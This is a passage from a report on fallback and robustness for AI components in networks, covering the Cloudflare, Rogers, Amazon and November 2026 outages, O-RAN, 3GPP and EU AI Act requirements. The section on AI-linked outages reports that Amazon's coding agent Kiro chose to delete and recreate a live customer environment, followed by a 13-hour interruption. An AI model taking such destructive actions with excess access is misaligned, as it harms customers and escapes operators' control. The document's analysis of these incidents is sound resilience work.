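| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and people start investigating a minute later |
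| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to an older version of the traffic software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the bot filter's file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Finding the cause took 2 hours and 9 minutes of the 3 hours and 2 minutes between the first errors and the main repair. The symptoms were misleading because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on Cloudflare's own systems, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers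 suspected a flood attack because there had been several very large ones recently. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw server errors rather than lost connections, so the links were working.

The step at 13:05 is the incident's best evidence that fallback works. The engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to older software, even though they didn't yet know what was wrong.

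### Failing open and failing closed

A change that improved access control set off this outage, and a more robust model would have made no difference. Human approval of each file wasn't realistic, because there was a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day. Someone could have reviewed the permissions change, but they might not have known about the old query that made it dangerous.

A length check would have prevented the outage if the software had kept using the previous file whenever a new one failed the check. Both measures are ordinary software engineering, so the outage somewhat supports the view that AI components need the same care as any other program. One of Cloudflare's first remedies was to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

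Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing a repeat, identifies two places where the fault could have stopped. The program that read the file could have used a safe default, though the bot filter would then have run without its latest tuning. Failing that, the traffic software could have let requests through when the filter crashed.

Letting requests through is an example of failing open, which means that when a check stops working, the system carries on as if everything had passed. A fire exit that unlocks in a power cut fails open in this sense. A system that fails closed refuses everything instead, like a bank vault that stays locked when the power goes out.

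The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites that used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those that ignored the scores were unaffected. A separate value for "no score available" would have let each website's operator decide how to handle those requests.

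The right choice depends on what the filter protects. A news site would probably rather let bots in for three hours than shut out all its readers. A bank might be better off closing its login page, since bots could otherwise use the time to try stolen passwords.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare was making a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that is causing problems.

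Before the December 5 outage, Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule. Doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and the change reached every server within seconds. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the incident as a case of a reliability system causing the harm.

The December bug crashed only the older traffic software, which had kept running when the newer version crashed in November. An operator that keeps an old method as a backup should therefore expect it to have faults of its own.

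By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished its repairs. Most configuration changes now go through a staged rollout with automatic reversal. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no good file, each service fails open or closed, as its engineers chose in advance, and the bot filter fails open. The repairs also rely partly on AI, which Cloudflare uses to review code for violations of its new engineering rules.

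Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the November fault appeared as soon as a server loaded the file. A fault that takes hours to appear could still get past the early stages.

### Outages linked to AI agents

Cloudflare's outages began with changes that people had made. The press blamed an AI agent for a smaller incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, but the company blamed its own staff.

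According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also says the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

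The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which doesn't deny that they were involved. An agent with too much access would fit both accounts. The accounts do conflict over a second outage. Amazon employees linked it to another of the company's AI tools, while Amazon says it never affected AWS.

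Amazon's remedies included requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. Review suits this case better than fallback, because switching off an agent doesn't restore what it has deleted.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week. In one, customers couldn't check out for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved an AI tool, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that it had not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

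In the one incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon regards this as user error, but the engineer was also the human check on the tool and did not catch the mistake.

Neither case involved a telecom network, but an operator's repair agent could also have too much access or rely on outdated documentation.

### The outages of November 2026

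Nine large organisations had outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. Officials had to counter speculation about attackers and "unchecked AI", as Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, reports. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what was known about each one:

| Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load |
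| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An overloaded telecom network, possibly because of a new router |
| Workday | Programs at the recovery site wrote to the live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for flaws in the programming language PHP |
| Apple | An internal update |
| Anthropic, United Airlines, Marriott | No details of the cause published |

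None of the published causes is a failed AI component, and Hochstein found no reports of an attack. AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner blames organisations rushing to patch flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly gave Congress a similar explanation, but Hochstein found explicit reporting of a link to patching only for the NSA's outage.

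The timing may also be chance. Downdetector, a website that counts users' complaints, received 6.4 million reports from the US in a week, four times the usual number. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes its research director as saying that it looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector's figures for the US and UK show that large outages have become rarer since about 2022, though complaints can't show what caused the outages.

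Two of the nine outages involved backup arrangements. Workday's recovery site, which was supposed to protect the live system, damaged the live data instead. At Microsoft, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the service could normally have handled these conditions together, but the defect made servers stop responding. The service then automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. Microsoft attributed the outage to a "cascading failure" (Kelly, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

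### What Rogers lost along with its network

On 8 July 2022, an outage at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off mobile, home internet or business services for more than 12 million customers. Full recovery took about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to a filter that engineers deleted while tidying up router settings. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers. Without it, the routers received far more than they could process, and because they had no overload limit, they started crashing within two minutes.

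Rogers engineers normally logged in to the routers over a separate management network, but that network depended on the core that had just failed, so the company had to send people to the sites. Its staff also used Rogers phones, so it sent them SIM cards from other operators. The engineers couldn't see the routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they were unsure which one to undo. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. As at Cloudflare, an attack seemed possible early on, and Rogers' technology chief warned two competitors of a possible attack.

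Rogers deleted the filter during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. It had rated the upgrade as high-risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase because the earlier ones had gone well. The change therefore didn't need a laboratory test or senior approval. An operator could make the same mistake by giving a repair agent more freedom after a run of successes, because those successes are poor evidence that a different kind of change will be safe.

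Rogers customers' phones did not automatically switch to another operator for 9-1-1 calls, although some newer phones did, and some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks. Rogers' base stations were still transmitting even though the core behind them was down. If they had stopped transmitting too, more phones would probably have looked for another network.

Rogers has since built a separate management network and connected its operations centre through other providers as well. In a July 2026 letter listed in the CRTC's *General Information* on the case, Rogers told the regulator that it had put in place all the measures Xona Partners had recommended.

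### What a fallback depends on

Cloudflare had a milder version of Rogers' problem. Its security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed, and many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important internal services. Similarly, an operator should be able to disable a faulty xApp without sending the command through the RIC that runs it. Attackers could also use a backup route, so it needs strong authentication and its own log.

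**Fallback needs a trigger that still works during an outage.** Cloudflare's bot filter had no automatic switch to an older file, so fallback had to wait until people found the cause. The kill switch in December relied on code that failed when someone used it. Rogers customers' phones never received the signal that should have sent them to another network. The safest trigger is one that needs no message, such as the time limit on RIC commands described earlier.

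Fallback needs spare capacity. Suppose ten servers each run at 80% of capacity. If two fail, the other eight have to run at 100%. If a third fails, the remaining seven would have to run at 114%, so they may fail as well. Demand also surges during recovery. After Cloudflare had fixed the file, a backlog of login attempts slowed its customer dashboard until about 15:30. Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect, so that millions of them wouldn't overload the network again.

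Fallback also requires enough engineers to do the agent's work. If an agent makes 200 repairs a day and each would take an engineer half an hour, replacing it takes 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 engineers on eight-hour shifts. An operator that cut its staff after introducing the agent may not have that many.

Fallback depends on staff who remember how to handle faults. Suppose 20 engineers handle 100 faults a month, or five each. If an agent takes over 95 of those, each engineer gets one fault every four months, and it will probably be a hard one. New staff may never learn the routine cases. These engineers would have to take over when the agent has failed and everything is urgent.

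Practice can slow this loss. Cloudflare began with small-team exercises and then held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. Xona Partners also recommends drills, partly because they uncover weaknesses in the network itself. An operator could switch off its AI scheduler in a few cells each month and let engineers handle some faults without the agent. It would also get an up-to-date measurement of how much the fallback reduces performance. Workday's outage is a reason to start small and to prevent the backup system from writing to live data during a test.

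### When an attacker wants the fallback

Attackers who force a fallback are a serious problem where the older method is less secure than the AI. Mobile networks already have this problem, because fake base stations can push some phones onto 2G, which has weak encryption.

A bot filter that fails open is an obvious target, because anyone who can crash it gets their bots in. If it fails closed, the same attacker could shut out every visitor. Keeping the last good file is better than either, because the attacker still faces a filter that is only slightly out of date. If there is no good file, a simple limit on requests from each address would still stop the crudest bots.

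The right response also depends on how much of the traffic a failure affects. If one strange request makes the filter return an error, the system should refuse that request, or attackers will send more like it. If every request produces an error, the filter itself has probably broken, and failing open makes more sense.

An attacker gains less by forcing other AI components onto their fallbacks. The power-saving rApp's fallback switches on all the cells, which wastes electricity but keeps phones connected. Disabling a repair agent is more harmful, especially during another attack, because engineers then have to do the agent's work while they deal with the intruder.

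Attackers still have an opportunity when there is no planned fallback. During Cloudflare's November outage, some customers could restore their websites by routing traffic around Cloudflare, but this also removed its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them. A bypass set up in a hurry may stay open long after the filter is working again.

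## Whether AI-specific protection should be required

Cloudflare decided for itself which of its services should fail open, and it voluntarily published its account of the November outage. Another company could keep a filter that fails closed by accident and tell nobody. Hardly anyone disputes that networks need general security rules, but people disagree about whether standards or laws should also specify how well a model must withstand bad input and what must happen when it fails.

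### The case for rules and the case against

Critics of AI-specific rules point out that defences go out of date quickly. A rule from early 2016 might well have required defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated that July.

Opponents of a requirement also worry that it would distract operators from basic security. Gajjar and colleagues report that the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre blamed a large proportion of telecom breaches on basic flaws, such as default passwords. An operator with a fixed security budget may have to spend less on fixing those flaws to pay for retraining classifiers.

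Supporters of rules argue that a buyer can't tell from an xApp's signature whether its model fails on slightly altered input. Gajjar and colleagues cite a US government review of open RAN, which acknowledged that checks at onboarding often miss dormant code, outdated libraries and backdoors. They suggest operators may one day get xApps from marketplaces like phone app stores, where malicious apps still get past the checks despite years of practice at catching them. A vendor that spends money on making its model robust also has trouble proving that it is, so a cheaper, weaker product may win the contract.

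Then there is the question of who pays for an outage. Suppose a non-AI fallback costs an operator €500,000 a year and prevents one large outage every ten years. Each outage would cost the operator €2 million in refunds and lost business, and would cost its customers €20 million. The fallback saves the operator €200,000 a year on average, so on commercial grounds alone it isn't worth buying. If the customers' losses count too, it saves €2.2 million a year. (These are made-up figures.)

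A government can also leave the method to the operator and punish failures afterwards. Gajjar and colleagues mention SK Telecom in South Korea, where malware led to a leak of 26.96 million user records. The government fined the company and ordered security upgrades. This approach works for a leak, which people eventually notice, but less well for a model that gives one group of customers slightly worse service, because the regulator may never hear of it.

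### What O-RAN requires of a model

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications come closest to a set of AI rules for mobile networks. They are voluntary, but an operator can make them binding on a vendor by putting them in a contract.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reports that its security group reviewed two catalogues of machine-learning threats in 2024, one from the software security foundation OWASP and one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The group added 39 AI threats to its threat report, which then covered more than 160 threats, and derived requirements from them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's March 2025 summary lists eight AI items under the heading "Mandatory Requirements", and its 2026 summary lists 14. The six additions are distillation, ensembles, retraining, explainable models, "robust" models, and hiding a model's energy use and response time.

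Distillation was therefore added to the list about ten years after Carlini and Wagner first defeated it. Critics of rules worry that they will be out of date in this way.

A tester would need different evidence for different items:

| What a tester could check | Items on the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Whether a control works | Integrity, confidentiality and access control for models; authentication and authorisation for AI |
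| Whether the vendor used a method | Adversarial training, distillation, ensembles, retraining, feature selection, model splitting, differential privacy |
| Whether the result is good enough, once someone sets a threshold | Poisoning prevention, secure and clean data, robust models, explainable models, hidden energy use and response time |

(Differential privacy adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. The entry on authentication for "AI" may be a misprint. In 2025 the same entry read "A1", which is the link between the two RICs, and the two versions would require different things.)

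The option in the middle row is the weakest because a vendor could train its model on input changes too small to make a practical difference and still report that it had done adversarial training. In Chiejina and colleagues' test, training on small changes did little to protect against larger changes to spectrograms. It also wouldn't make much sense to apply every method to every model. Splitting up, distilling and adding an ensemble around a classifier as small as the interference xApp's would be a lot of work, given that it produces only a yes-or-no answer.

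How strongly an item binds a vendor depends on its wording in the full specification. O-RAN's drafting rules, like 3GPP's, give "shall" and "should" separate meanings, and O-RAN's also ban "must" except in quotations. A summary entry that reads only "adversarial training" contains neither word, so a buyer has to look up the clause behind it. The threats themselves create no obligations. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that the group changed it from a specification to a report because it contains no binding requirements.

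The buyer also has to check which edition its contract names. ETSI's June 2025 edition reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN requirements, although the O-RAN ALLIANCE had reached version 11 that February. The ETSI edition's table of contents lists clauses on passwords, logs, certificates and programming interfaces, but none on AI.

### What the tests cover

The security group usually updates its requirements and its tests three times a year, which is faster than critics of standards tend to assume. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025* summarises the changes of late 2025, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* does the same for early 2026. With the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summary from July 2026, they show where the work went:

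| Release | Changes to requirements that affect AI | Changes to tests |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | New AI security requirements; protection of sensitive data in the near-real-time RIC and xApps | Encrypted links, fronthaul, signature checks |
| Early 2026 | Checks on what a model depends on; continuous monitoring of AI | MACsec, passwords, ports, authorisation |
| July 2026 | Handling of rollback and failed updates for all application software | MACsec, certificates, malformed fronthaul messages, logging |

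None of the three summaries mentions a test that gives a model altered data and counts its mistakes. The summaries describe only changes, so an older test could exist. But two consecutive releases added AI requirements, and it would be odd for the summaries to leave out the tests for them.

Model dependencies, such as third-party libraries or existing models that the vendor built on, are a good example of the pace. In early 2026 the group added dependencies to its study of AI threats and, in the same release, required checks on them. It also gave evasion threats their own risk assessments in that release, a year after adversarial training had appeared on the list.

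Access control has matured further. The group judged that its March 2026 specifications had reached "Initial" on the CISA zero-trust scale, the stage it had been working towards.

In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE introduced a security certificate for radio units, which don't run xApps. Its plans for 2026 also covered the distributed unit and the management system, which contains the non-real-time RIC, but contained no mention of the near-real-time RIC. So operators can't yet ask for this certificate for the platform that runs the interference xApp.

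A robustness requirement can be specific enough for a laboratory to test. For example, the interference xApp might have to detect 90% of jammers even when an attacker controls another application on the same RIC, knows the xApp's defence and can change each input number by up to 0.1. If the laboratory tests 1,000 attacked recordings, a model that detects exactly 90% in the long run will sometimes score a little higher by luck. If the pass mark is 916 detections, such a model passes only about one time in 20.

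The attack is harder to standardise than the statistics, and critics of rules are largely right on this point. Because the attacker knows the defence, the laboratory's staff have to redesign the attack for each product, and an unskilled team will pass a vulnerable model. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same xApp. The O-RAN ALLIANCE could publish a fixed set of attacks as a minimum, but vendors would then train against that set, and a pass would be little evidence that the product could withstand a new attack.

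### Studies and advice without binding force

3GPP's security group has studied similar threats in its *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), a Release 18 technical report on AI in the 5G radio network. A November 2022 draft (3GPP, 2022) treats data poisoning as a key issue and is marked on its cover as not for implementation. Technical reports create no duties for equipment makers unless 3GPP puts a requirement into a technical specification.

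Some core network requirements have taken that step. 3GPP's main 5G security specification requires an NWDAF to be authorised before it can fetch a trained model from another NWDAF. This controls which NWDAFs can get the model, but doesn't specify how robust the model must be. The Release 19 rules for AI in the radio link, described earlier, cover monitoring a model and switching it off.

ETSI's June 2025 report on AI in telecoms covers issues specific to networks, such as whether a model travels over the channels that carry signalling or those that carry user data, but it sets no requirements. ETSI's requirements are in a separate, general standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which applies to any AI system meant for real use, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI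 model security* reports that the standard has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. A European standard of this kind is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

In the United States, an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, produced reports on AI and on 6G in 2025 and 2026. The council's advice binds operators only if the FCC turns it into a rule.

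### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires robustness, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which covers public telecom networks, data centres and content delivery networks.

The preamble describes such a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure itself, or people's health and safety, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

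Cloudflare's bot filter is therefore probably outside Article 15, even though its failure stopped much of the company's traffic. The interference xApp and Ericsson's AI scheduler are probably outside it too, because they improve throughput and don't protect anyone. The power-saving rApp is harder to classify. The Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and an rApp that switched off the only cell in a valley could stop someone from calling an ambulance. A vendor would argue that saving electricity isn't a safety function. Until regulators or courts settle such cases, operators can't assume that Article 15 protects them when they buy an AI component.

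For systems that do qualify, the main duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. An operator that builds a system for its own use becomes the provider. Article 15 requires the following:

- The system has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and the instructions have to state its accuracy.
- It has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but the Act doesn't insist on them.
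- If it keeps learning in use, the provider has to limit the risk that its own biased outputs shape its later training.
- It has to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained models and evasion.

The Act sets no minimum standard of performance for any of these. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, so the people who write them will still face the problem of testing. The advantage of such general wording is that it won't go out of date the way a list of methods does.

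Article 14 also requires human oversight, which means people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. This is closer to Deutsche Telekom's approach, in which a team watches the AI agents and can halt them, than to having people approve every change.

The Act originally applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. Vendors can confirm the current date in the amended text. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Operators keep network equipment for years, so some AI components could stay exempt for a long time.

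### Reporting an AI fault

An operator usually has to report a large outage, whether a cut cable or a faulty AI model caused it. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires a telecom operator to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The limit is two days if the incident causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Rogers restored its network in about 26 hours, so it isn't clear that a similar outage would qualify unless it also caused a death or serious harm. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have fewer reporting duties under the Act.

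In the US, the FCC's outage rules have long used a reporting threshold of 900,000 user-minutes (users affected multiplied by the outage's length in minutes) for outages lasting at least 30 minutes. Suppose the power-saving rApp wrongly switches off cells and leaves 5,000 people without service for two hours. That is 600,000 user-minutes, so the operator wouldn't have to report the outage under this threshold. The same fault could recur every week in a different town without any single outage reaching the threshold.

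Thresholds like these limit the number of reports regulators receive, but they suit failures that happen all at once. An evasion attack that slows one cell at a time is unlikely to reach any of them. Regulators could ask operators to state in each outage report whether an AI component was involved, and to send a yearly count of smaller faults. They would first have to define "involved". Amazon, for example, called its coding agent's role in an outage a coincidence, so it would presumably not have reported AI involvement.

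### How the requirements compare

| | Access | Model robustness | Fallback | Human oversight | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN specifications | Detailed, with tests | On the list, with no pass mark in the summaries | Rollback of failed software updates | Not on the AI list | Logs and alarms; a public process for reporting flaws |
| 3GPP specifications | Yes, including models in the core | No level set | Yes, for AI in the radio link | No approval step | None for AI faults |
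| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Yes, as part of cybersecurity | Yes, in general terms | Optional | Yes | Serious incidents |
| NIS2 | Yes | Nothing specific to AI | Backups and continuity plans for the whole operator | Nothing specific to AI | Significant incidents |
| FCC outage rules | No | No | No | No | Large outages |

The robustness column has plenty of entries, but an operator couldn't use any of them to reject a particular xApp. The fallback column has gaps, even though fallback is much easier to test. An operator can disable the interference xApp in one cell and measure whether phones stay connected and how far throughput drops. This test requires no skill in attacking models, and its result doesn't depend on which attacks are currently popular.

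A rule could therefore require that calls, especially emergency calls, continue when any AI component stops or the operator switches it off. The vendor would choose the method, which removes much of the objection that rules go out of date. The rule wouldn't cover a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because someone has to notice the errors before the operator can switch it off. It also doesn't suit repair agents. For those, a regulator could ask how many engineers can do the agent's work and when they last did it.
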